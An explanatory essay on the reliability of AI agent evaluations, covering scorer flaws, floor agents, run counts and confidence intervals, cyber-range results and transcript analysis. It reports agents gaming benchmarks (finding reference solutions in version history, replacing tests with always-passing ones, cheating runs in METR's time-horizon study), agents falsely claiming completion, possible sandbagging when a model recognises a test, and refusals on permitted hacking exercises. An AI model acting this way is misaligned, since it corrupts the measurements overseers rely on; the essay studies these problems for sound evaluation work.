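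KernelBench tests the ability to write fast kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors. Its scorer runs each kernel and a reference program on random inputs and compares the results. The inputs vary only in their values, not in their shape or memory layout, so a kernel that fails on other shapes can still pass. For some tasks, the correct output doesn't depend on the values either. One task takes the average of a softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The n probabilities always add up to 1, so their average is always 1/n. A program that outputs this constant passes without computing a softmax. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests, checked them by hand, and applied them to a published set of kernels. The share of correct kernels was about 31 percentage points lower than reported.

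Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes improvements to the tasks and tests, and a guideline for checking whether a claimed speed is plausible. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) still describes the benchmark's check as a small sample of inputs of one fixed shape.

### The repair of a hacking benchmark

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications, which is a dangerous capability. Zhu and colleagues found two serious faults in the benchmark when they used their checklist to revise it.

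One type of attack extracts information from a database by making it pause when a guess is right and then timing the reply. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log. A command can appear in the log without running, so agents passed by putting it anywhere in a query. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

In another type of attack, the agent has to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The scorer checked only whether anything had contacted that server, and the agent could contact it directly because both were on the same network. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when agents passed this part consistently in trial runs. After they blocked the direct connection, success rates fell by 10%.

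Scores inflated in this way can prompt unnecessary protections and can also hide real progress. A model that only writes the pause command gets the same mark as a later model that carries out the attack, so the score doesn't rise even though the later model is more dangerous.

### Floor agents

Evaluators can catch many of these faults by running *floor agents*, which plainly lack the skill being tested. A floor agent may do nothing, act at random, or only exploit the scorer. The idle agent exposes tasks where the starting state already counts as success. The random agent exposes answers that are easy to guess, such as the τ-bench tasks whose required text is just "4". The agent that exploits the scorer shows how high a score an agent could get while ignoring the task.

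The table gives the floors that Zhu and colleagues measured. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance software jobs, and in BIRD, agents turn questions into database queries.

| Benchmark | Floor agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Does nothing | 38% |
| τ-bench, airline | Prints the whole database | 40% |
| τ-bench, retail | Does nothing | 6% |
| τ-bench, retail | Prints the whole database | 9.6% |
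| SWE-Lancer | Replaces the tests with one that always passes | 100% |
| BIRD | Does nothing | 0% |

An agent that does nothing takes minutes to write, but only one of the ten benchmarks assessed had published results for a trivial agent. That benchmark was GAIA, and its trivial agent was a search engine.

It is better to report results separately for the tasks an idle agent passes and the tasks that require action, beside the floor. Subtracting the floor from the real score is wrong because it can hide large differences between agents. The airline set has 50 tasks, and the idle agent passes 19 of them. Suppose two agents each pass 25 tasks, or 50%. The first passes all 19 of the idle agent's tasks and 6 of the other 31. The second passes only 5 of the 19, because it gives in to customers who ask for forbidden changes, but it passes 20 of the 31. Subtraction gives both agents 12 points, but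 on the tasks that require action, the first succeeds 19% of the time and the second 65%.

A low floor is weaker evidence than a high one. BIRD's 0% floor shows that an agent can't pass by doing nothing, but a cleverer floor agent might still pass.

### Exploiting the scorer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the search for cleverer floor agents. Their system, BenchJack, has a coding agent study how a benchmark works and then write a program that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The program may use only the information and actions available to a model during an ordinary evaluation. On nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, these programs scored close to 100% without solving any tasks. Wang and colleagues found 219 flaws. Some let the agent alter results that the scorer trusts, and others leave the correct answers where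 the agent can get them.

Wang and colleagues then alternately attacked and repaired four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on WebArena and OSWorld it fell to zero within three rounds. This means only that BenchJack found no further exploits on those two benchmarks, and a stronger model might still find some.

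BenchJack shows what scorers would accept, but it doesn't show what agents do when nobody asks them to cheat. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for unprompted cheating in 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that successive models had all passed, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited the benchmark 24% of the time and Claude Fable 5 did so 73% of the time, often by finding the reference solution in the project's version history. The figure then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The models ran under different settings, so these figures can't be used to judge how inclined each one is to cheat.

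Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had exploited the benchmark on 12 of those 13. A reader who saw only the scores would have thought the newer model was worse at programming.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose a measure of how much a shortcut adds:

- mislead gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

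In the paired comparisons, scores with and without the shortcut differed by 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 is the difference between no credit and full credit. These comparisons cover only tasks where researchers have found a shortcut and have a score without it, so the range isn't an estimate for agent benchmarks in general. A high score can also be misleading without any cheating. One task asked for an efficient sorting procedure, and the agent submitted a published design already known to be optimal. It received full marks, although the record of the run contained no search for a solution. The run is good evidence that the agent can supply a known answer, so the full marks are a problem only if they are taken as evidence that it can discover one.

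Luo and colleagues also found that blocking one exploit may not be enough, because agents can reach the same hidden information by another route. So after each repair, the team replays the old exploit, runs fresh agents on the task, and checks that honest solutions still pass.

### Competent work that fails

Overly strict tasks and scorers hide ability, which weakens any safety case based on inability. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, originally checked some answers against details of live websites. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section broke. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the UI-TARS agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Thirteen tasks out of 46 is 28%, so the estimate implies that the agent would have passed every broken task.

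In July 2025, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* announced fixes for more than 300 reported problems, which took about ten people two months. Some tasks had rejected valid solutions their designers had not thought of, such as adding an extension to change a program's background. The lab mostly changed the scorers rather than the instructions. Problems remain, since Epoch AI reports that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks still depend on live data.

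Unit tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one case, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that didn't appear in the task description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Because OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 often failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500.

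These strict tests also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. Passing a task like this is evidence that the model has seen the answer, and failing it is little evidence of poor programming ability.

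OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Most of the faults are overly strict tests or missing instructions, though engineers found that the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was tests that checked too little. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones. In the budget experiments, average scores on this benchmark stayed near 70%. Broken tasks may explain some of these flat capability curves, because extra tokens can't help an agent guess a function name that appears only in a hidden test.

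Fixing faulty tasks can raise scores considerably. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold rose by 12.1%. Nine tasks had relied on outside software or websites that later changed. Eight had allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Another task's instructions specified one database language, but its tests required a different one. Some tasks that no agent had passed turned out to be solvable.

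Even a known error rate may not be enough to correct a score. In a sample of 500 BIRD tasks, 11.65% of the reference answers were wrong. Zhu and colleagues adjust for an error rate e as follows:

- corrected score = e + (1 − 2e) × reported score

This lowers the top agent's score from 74.9% to 69.1%. But the formula holds only if the agent matches wrong references as often as right ones and is correct whenever it disagrees with a wrong one. A skilled agent should rarely reproduce a reference's mistake. If it never did, all its passes would come from the 88.35% of tasks with correct references, and its score on those would be 84.8%. The reported score is too high or too low depending on how often the agent matches wrong references, so the evaluator has to repair the references.

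A scorer can also be too strict by counting refusals as failures. If an agent refuses a hacking task in four of ten runs, fails in three and passes in three, it scores 30%, even though it passed half of the runs in which it tried. Evaluators should report the number of refusals, failures and passes. τ-bench is too loose on refusals, because an agent that refuses every request passes the impossible tasks without checking any rules.

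### Partial credit and tolerances

On a pass/fail test, an agent that stopped one step short gets the same score as one that never started. Some benchmarks therefore award credit for *milestones*, or intermediate results. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a set of 108 computer tasks, each with many weighted checkpoints. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The leaderboard gives both the share of tasks that an agent completed in full and the average share of checkpoints it passed.

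Suppose an attack on a practice network has 32 steps, and the objective is to copy a protected database at the last one. An agent completes the first 22 and then stops. Its pass/fail score is 0 and its milestone score is 22/32, or 69%. Neither score measures its chance of finishing, which could be very different for two agents with the same milestone score. If an agent had a 90% chance of completing each of the ten remaining steps, it would finish 35% of the time (0.9^10). If it almost entirely lacked a skill needed for one of those steps, and so had a 1% chance of completing it, it would finish 0.4% of the time (0.9^9 × 0.01).

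The score also depends on how the steps are weighted. If the first 22 steps would take an expert 6 of the 20 hours needed for the whole attack, weighting by time gives the agent 30% instead of 69%. Averaging over several runs can also obscure whether an agent ever succeeds. Ten runs that all stop at step 22 average 69%, and ten runs of which seven finish and three fail almost at once average about the same, but only the second agent ever reaches the database. An evaluator should therefore report how often the agent attained the objective, along with the furthest step of each run. With enough data, milestones can also help estimate the chance of full success.

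An agent can earn credit for milestones that don't bring it closer to the objective. For example, it may collect ten passwords and earn credit for each, even though none of them opens the machine that holds the database. CVE-Bench had a similar flaw, because its scorer rewarded the pause command even though it had no effect. A milestone is more informative if the agent can't reach the objective without it and if the scorer checks the resulting state of the network. The 22 steps may still matter in their own right, because a human attacker could take over at step 23.

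Numerical tolerances raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Rounding can make two correct kernels give slightly different results, so a scorer has to accept small differences. If it accepts errors of up to 0.01 and all the correct values are around 0.001, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. If it requires exact equality, correct kernels will fail. XLANG Lab widened several tolerances in OSWorld-Verified, for instance by accepting a range of shades for "green" and ignoring currency signs in spreadsheets. It also replaced pass/fail comparisons of some documents with a score between 0 and 1, so one stray space no longer fails a document, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

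Evaluators can test a tolerance on work they already know to be correct or faulty. Sarkar assembled correct and deliberately faulty kernels, and set a separate tolerance for each type of operation and number format. The new check also used more varied inputs and a high-precision reference, and it caught every faulty kernel and passed every correct one on five classes of graphics processor.

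## How many runs a claim needs

Even with a sound scorer, a few runs leave a wide range of possible values for p. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an early checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the attack in three of ten runs. No model had finished it before. A later checkpoint finished it in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

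### What ten runs can show

For three passes in ten runs, the exact 95% interval for p is 7% to 65%. If p were below 7%, the agent would pass three or more runs in ten less than 2.5% of the time, and if p were above 65%, it would pass three or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. For six passes in ten, the interval is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first.

Fisher's exact test is the usual way to compare two small sets of runs. The two checkpoints passed nine of their twenty runs between them. If those nine passes had fallen at random among the twenty runs, they would have split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time, so the difference is not significant. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

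The later checkpoint may still have been better. It also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs, while the early checkpoint could not finish it. The number of steps completed also shows differences that a pass-or-fail result leaves out. The early checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

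Whether ten runs are enough depends on the claim. One genuine pass is enough to show that a model can complete the attack under these conditions. Estimating an attacker's chance of success in five attempts takes many more runs. Three passes in ten are compatible with a pass rate p anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which puts the chance of at least one pass in five attempts anywhere from about 30% to over 99%.

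### Every run a pass

AISI's newest range produced results at the other extreme. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The run counts come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

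| Model | Range | Passes | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

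Twelve passes out of twelve are compatible with an agent that fails about one run in four, because such an agent would pass all twelve about 2.7% of the time (0.74^12). They do rule out an agent that passes only occasionally, by luck.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra's total is 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. Leaving that run out is fair if the fault was equally likely to hit any run. But a fault is more likely to hit a long run, and a struggling agent may take longer. Counting the run as a failure gives 11 of 12 and an interval of 62% to almost 100%. The conclusion holds either way, which is a good reason to report both results.

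Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so pass counts can't separate them, but solving times can. Constantin gives a median solving time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The widely reported time of 5 hours 18 minutes, at a cost of $50, is the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs. Picking the fastest run selects for luck, so its time is a poor guide to how long the next run will take.

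These intervals cover only chance differences between runs. Thesis9 reports that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly what an attacker with a foothold would have. If the claim was about breaking in from outside, a thousand more runs with the same mistake would have narrowed the interval around the wrong quantity.

### Every run a failure

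If the agent fails all n runs, the estimate of p is zero, but p may not be. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the failures leave plausible:

- upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large

| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
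| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Five runs per task, a common number in agent evaluations, therefore can't rule out an agent that succeeds almost half the time, even if all five fail. An agent whose p equals the upper bound has a 95% chance of passing at least once in another n runs. In a safety case, an evaluator who has seen ten failures in ten runs thus can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker with ten attempts would get in. To show that this attacker's chance is below 10%, the evaluator would need about 285 failures in a row.

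In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests in which evaluators try to make a model produce harmful output. No harmful outputs from 520 independent prompts give an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. How useful this result is depends on the harm rates being compared. If a dangerous model has a rate of 1% and an acceptable one has a rate of 0.5%, the result shifts the odds towards the acceptable model by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, and the evaluator has learned almost nothing about which kind of model was tested.

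Evaluators can easily overcount n. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. An independent trial means restarting the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Likewise, an agent's submissions in one of McFadyen and colleagues' runs, which can number up to 999, all belong to a single trial. An evaluator who counted each wrong submission as a separate failure could report an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate from just one run.

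### Would the test have found it?

If an agent fails all thirty runs on a practice server, the upper bound on its success rate is about 10%, whether the server was working or had crashed. The bound is correct for a crashed server, where the success rate p is zero, but it doesn't show whether the agent can hack. The evaluator needs to know how often a model that has the capability would succeed under the same procedure.

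Kaur calls that rate q1, and uses q0 for the rate with a model that does not pose the elevated risk. After n independent trials without a success, the odds that the model is dangerous change by this factor:

- change in odds = ((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n

If the procedure succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models (q1) and 10% of the time against acceptable ones (q0), one failure divides the odds of danger by nine. If both rates are 90%, a failure leaves the odds unchanged, because the procedure succeeds equally often with either kind of model. If q1 is 90% and q0 is 85%, five failures together provide slightly less evidence than one failure in the first case. The procedure therefore needs both a high success rate against dangerous models and a lower one against acceptable models.

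Evaluators can measure q1 by running exactly the same test on a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them, and that without this rate nobody can weigh a null result.

In the Zero Energy tests, the Astra runs are close to a positive control. They show that a model can solve the range and that the scoring recognises a solution, so a broken range can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. Those failures are good evidence that Sol lacks the Astra models' ability on this network, but weaker evidence that it couldn't get in at all. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Sol had the best result in a comparison on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, so it is a strong hacking model. Thesis9 also relays AISI's caution that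 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

A control much stronger than the tested model can hide this sort of problem, because it may finish within a budget that a slower but still dangerous model would exceed. The best control only just has the capability the evaluator is worried about. Even then, both models have to try equally hard. If the tested model recognises the evaluation and holds back, the q1 measured on the control is too high, and the null result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

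### Two passes in five

A success is easier to interpret than a failure, but a single one may be a fluke. In a comparison of models at large token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task only if it passed at least two of five runs, to exclude flukes. How well this rule works depends on p.

| p | Chance of at least one pass in five | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
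| 1% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 99% |

Suppose an agent attempts each of 71 hacking exercises five times and has a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt. If one pass were enough, it would get credit for about 16 exercises. Requiring two passes protects well against occasional lucky guesses, since the agent would then get credit for only one or two.

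Requiring two passes in five runs misses more than half of the tasks on which p is 30%. It also misses nine in ten of the tasks an agent solves by sound work in one run of ten, and an attacker with many attempts would care about those. The rule doesn't help when a scorer accepts the same wrong answer every time. It is reasonable for comparing models, but evaluators who want to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability should find out how a lone success happened rather than discard it.

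McFadyen and colleagues use the rule to split progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that count as solved. Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs on those tasks, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves them.

| Part | Benchmarks with a significant improvement in newer models | Benchmarks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | All six | None |
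| Efficiency | Capture-the-flag exercises, HealthBench, TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Reliability | All except HealthBench | HealthBench |

Reach grew most on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag exercises. On those two and TerminalBench, newer models' reach and reliability both improved most on the harder tasks. Efficiency is hard to compare because a newer model's reach includes harder tasks, which take more tokens. But the researchers found much the same pattern when they looked only at tasks that every model could solve.

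Reach and reliability are not fully independent. If a new model raises p on a task from 20% to 50%, the task's chance of counting as reached rises from 26% to 81%. The new model may then appear newly able to solve the task, although the old one could already solve it one time in five. The rule also inflates measured reliability on tasks near the limit. A task with p = 20% enters the reliability average only when the model happens to pass it at least twice, and its average pass rate in those cases is 45%.

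### Estimating rare successes

If p is 1%, an evaluator has to run the agent about a hundred times to see one pass, and each run may last for hours. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed three ways to estimate such low probabilities from fewer runs.

One of them divides the task into milestones that the agent has to complete in order. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone, measure how often it reaches the next one, and multiply the rates. Suppose the attack on the practice server has five stages and the agent completes each 40% of the time. The product is 0.4^5, or about 1%. If evaluators ran the full task 100 times, they would have a 36% chance of seeing no passes. Making 100 attempts at each stage would take about the same total time if each stage takes a fifth as long as a full run, and the estimate would typically be within about 25% of the true value.

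The multiplication is valid only if every successful run goes through the milestones. Suppose the agent also has a 2% chance of finding a forgotten backup that contains the secret string. The real p is then about 3%, but the milestone estimate is still 1%. A later trial on ten small agent tasks found this weakness. When a pass required every intermediate answer in the set order, the estimates mostly matched the rates in full runs. When only the final answer counted, the method generally underestimated the success rate, and on seven of the ten tasks its 97.5% confidence interval missed the true rate.

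Milestones can also lead to overestimates of an agent's success rate. On one task in the same trial, the agent passed 1% of full runs, but the estimate was 4.3% when it started from a human-written solution to the first stage. In full runs, it had to build on its own first-stage solutions, which were poor.

DeepMind used another method, expert best-of-N, for stages the agent never completed. The model proposed several next steps, ranked by how likely it was to choose them, and an expert picked the first that seemed to make progress. The further down the list the expert had to go, the more help the agent had received, and the lower the estimate of its chance of succeeding alone.

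The expert method could underestimate success because it counted even the first step on the list as one bit of help, which halved the estimate. An agent that needed ten easy steps, and always ranked the right one first, would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024 even if it nearly always succeeded. On a debugging task in the later trial, the agent passed 30% of full runs, but the method's estimate was 5%. A modified version counted what share of the proposed steps would make progress, so an easy step barely lowered the estimate. The modified estimate was 30% on the debugging task but only 8% on another task where the true rate was 20%.

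As a last resort, DeepMind took a solution written by a person and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly those actions. This estimate leaves out every other way of completing the task, so it can be many times too low.

A safety case has to show that p is below some limit, so underestimating p is the wrong kind of error. None of the three methods gives an upper bound on p. Milestones are still useful for tasks with only one plausible route, and for finding which stage stops the agent.

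### Runs needed to compare two agents

A comparison needs more runs than a rough estimate, because both scores vary. A common approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is:

- runs of each agent ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, and d is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Halving d requires four times as many runs. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that for software repair on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. The formula gives the same numbers if s is 1.5 points, which is typical of the scores in the Bjarnason study. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so 36 runs require 18,000 attempts per agent.

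A claim about a single task often needs more runs. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, it would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to establish the differences between agents in the flight-delay experiment. They also compared a small model with a larger one from the same family. Over all their runs, the larger model's advantage was about seven times its standard error, too large to be chance. Yet with one randomly chosen run of each, the smaller model would have come out ahead 28% of the time.

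Someone who only wants a good result needs fewer runs. Choosing the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, improved the score almost as much as moving to the larger model. But three attempts gave very little evidence about which agent was better.

More runs don't make up for too few tasks. Kaur uses a standard correction for results that come in related groups:

- effective number of trials = number of trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

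Here m is the size of each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Kaur applies the formula to prompts written from the same template, but repeated runs of one task also form a group. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with five runs of each, and ρ is 0.5. The 500 runs are equivalent to about 167 independent trials. Doubling the runs per task raises this only to about 182, while doubling the number of tasks raises it to about 333.

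AISI's hacking suite contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview passed every run of all six. More runs on these tasks would add little. If the six were a random sample of such long tasks, the result would still be compatible with a model that dependably solved only 54% of all long tasks. AISI calculates the uncertainty in its published time horizons by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the runs, so having few long tasks widens the range, as it should.

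### Borrowing information from other tasks

With five runs per task, the estimate for any one task is imprecise, but results from the other tasks can improve it. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* treats each task's success probability p as a draw from a shared distribution, which it estimates from all the results. It then pulls each task's estimate towards the group average, most strongly for tasks with few runs.

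Suppose the average p on a group of hacking exercises is 20%, and the spread between exercises implies that the group average should count as much as five runs. The model in effect adds one pass and four failures to each exercise's record. The estimate for an exercise with three passes in five runs falls from 60% to 40%, and the estimate for one with no passes in five runs rises from 0% to 10%. Estimates adjusted this way are usually closer to the truth than the raw ones. AISI has released a framework of this kind, HiBayES, for evaluations whose results have several levels.

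For a dangerous capability, pulling estimates towards the group average can be misleading. If a model is weak at most hacking but can exploit one type of flaw, the adjustment will lower the estimate for the exercise that matters most. The evaluator can reduce this error by grouping exercises that need the same skill and by showing the raw counts next to the adjusted estimates.

*Item response theory*, which designers of school and professional exams use, goes further by estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test taker on one scale. Its three-parameter version includes guessing:

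- chance of passing = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the task separates strong test takers from weak ones. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that someone with almost no ability passes. On a question with five options, c might be 20%. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty then has a 60% chance of passing, compared with 50% in a model without guessing. Leaving c out makes weak test takers look more able than they are, because some of their passes were guesses.

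The scores of floor agents are a natural starting point for c, but the formula assumes that no agent does worse than the floor, which is false for some agent benchmarks. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, the GPT-4o agent scored below the idle one, because an active agent can spoil a task that an idle one leaves alone. The tasks an idle agent passes don't fit the model and need separate treatment. Estimating c also requires many results from weak agents on each task, which evaluators who test only a few leading models won't have.

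### Stopping when the answer is clear

Giving every task the same number of runs wastes money on tasks where the outcome is already obvious. AISI released optstop, a stopping tool meant to avoid this.

A bad stopping rule can inflate the reported pass rate. Suppose an evaluator runs the agent until its first pass and reports the share of runs that passed. If the true pass rate p is 30%, the evaluator will stop after one run 30% of the time and report 100%. Over many repetitions of this procedure, the reported rate averages 52%. The evaluator should fix the rule in advance and base it on the precision of the estimate, never on whether the latest result is favorable.

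Weak models present the opposite danger. A rule that measures uncertainty by how much the results vary would stop after five straight failures, because they don't vary at all. But an agent with p = 20% fails five times in a row 33% of the time. A rule for dangerous capabilities should instead require more runs until the upper bound on p falls below the level of concern. After five failures that bound is still 45%, so the tasks a model always seems to fail may need the most runs.

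### Taking luck out of the score

Poker is an extreme case of the problem, because the cards can outweigh skill over thousands of hands. Researchers who build poker programs use a method called AIVAT to adjust each result for luck, so that they need fewer games to tell which of two players is better.

The principle carries over to the practice server. Suppose the evaluator sets up each run with one of two network layouts, chosen by a coin toss, and estimates that the agent passes 50% of runs on the easy layout and 10% on the hard one. The average is 30%, so drawing the easy layout is worth 20 points of luck and drawing the hard one costs 20. The evaluator subtracts the luck from each result:

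| Layout | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Hard | 1.2 | 0.2 |

An adjusted score of 1.2 looks odd for a single run, but the adjustments average to zero because the coin is fair. This holds even if the evaluator's estimates of 50% and 10% are wrong, though the adjustments then remove less of the noise. If the estimates are right, the variance of the score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, and the evaluator needs about 19% fewer runs for the same precision.

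AIVAT makes such an adjustment at every chance event in a game. It can also adjust for a player's own random choices if the evaluator knows the probability of each one. A language model's token probabilities could in principle provide these, but many companies don't reveal them in full. The evaluator also needs a rough estimate of how promising each position is. A program can calculate this in poker, but it is much harder to judge whether an agent in a hacking run is better off after its fortieth command. The noise that is easiest to remove therefore comes from what the evaluator randomised, such as the layout.

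## Reading the record of a run

Suppose an agent passes the hacking exercise in three runs out of ten. In one run it finds the flaw in the login page and forges a cookie. In another it comes across the secret string in a log file, and in the third it copies the string from a walkthrough on the web. The scorer records three identical passes, so someone has to read the transcripts to find out how many came from hacking skill.

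The way evaluators classify cheating runs can change a result greatly. METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol from runs in which the model often cheated. METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

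### What a transcript adds

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record into inputs (instructions, tools and rules), execution (the agent's messages, its actions and the results) and outputs (the final answer and how the scorer graded it). Readers also need the inputs to tell whether an agent cheated, because they can't identify a forbidden action without knowing what the agent was told.

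In the hacking exercise, a reader could ask four questions about the route:

| Question | Suggests directed work | Suggests luck or blind search |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent form a plan? | It reads the login code and decides to test the cookie | It tries a stock list of attacks whatever it finds |
| Did its actions follow from what it had learned? | It forges a cookie in the format it saw in the code | It enters a password that nothing earlier in the run pointed to |
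| Did it recognise success? | It checks that the server accepts the cookie, then submits the string | It submits the right string among fifty others |
| Did it notice and repair errors? | It works out why the server rejected a cookie and corrects it | It repeats a failed command unchanged |

None of these signs is conclusive, since a skilled person may also begin with a stock list. The second question is the most useful, because the reader can answer it from the tool results without relying on the agent's explanation.

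Agents are often wrong about whether they have succeeded. Sediqin and colleagues confirmed between 17 and 55 false claims of completion per agent on 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. Some of these claims came from runs that the benchmark had recorded as full passes.

### The study of 6,390 hacking transcripts

AISI ran nine models on 71 private capture-the-flag exercises, ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two developers, which AISI calls A and B. In each run, the model could use up to 2.5 million tokens and submit any number of answers.

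The researchers began by reading a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. They then measured the length of all the transcripts, identified the types of message in them, and searched for phrases that signal a refusal. For a smaller set of transcripts, they had GPT-4.1 check each message for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". They spot-checked its answers but did not measure its error rate.

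Refusals were the clearest problem. About 30% of model B4's runs were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those runs were refusals. It usually submitted them through the answer tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. So in about 210 of its failed runs, it never really tried. Model B5 used a standard refusal phrase in 10% of its runs, and 31% of its runs contained a usage policy warning. Those figures don't show how many of its runs failed as a result, since a model can refuse once and then carry on.

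Early stopping is harder to interpret. For three models, 20% to 60% of messages on unsolved tasks were claims that the task was impossible, requests for more information or instructions to the user. These models may have given up too soon, or they may have run out of ideas. The newest model from each developer hardly ever sent such messages.

Broken tools explain little in AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, because every model could use every tool and malformed calls were rare. But some models stopped using the tools. AISI had told them to call one at every turn, and two did so less than half the time. Tool faults matter more in other evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues cite some in which tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and one in which installing missing software packages raised a hacking score by 10%.

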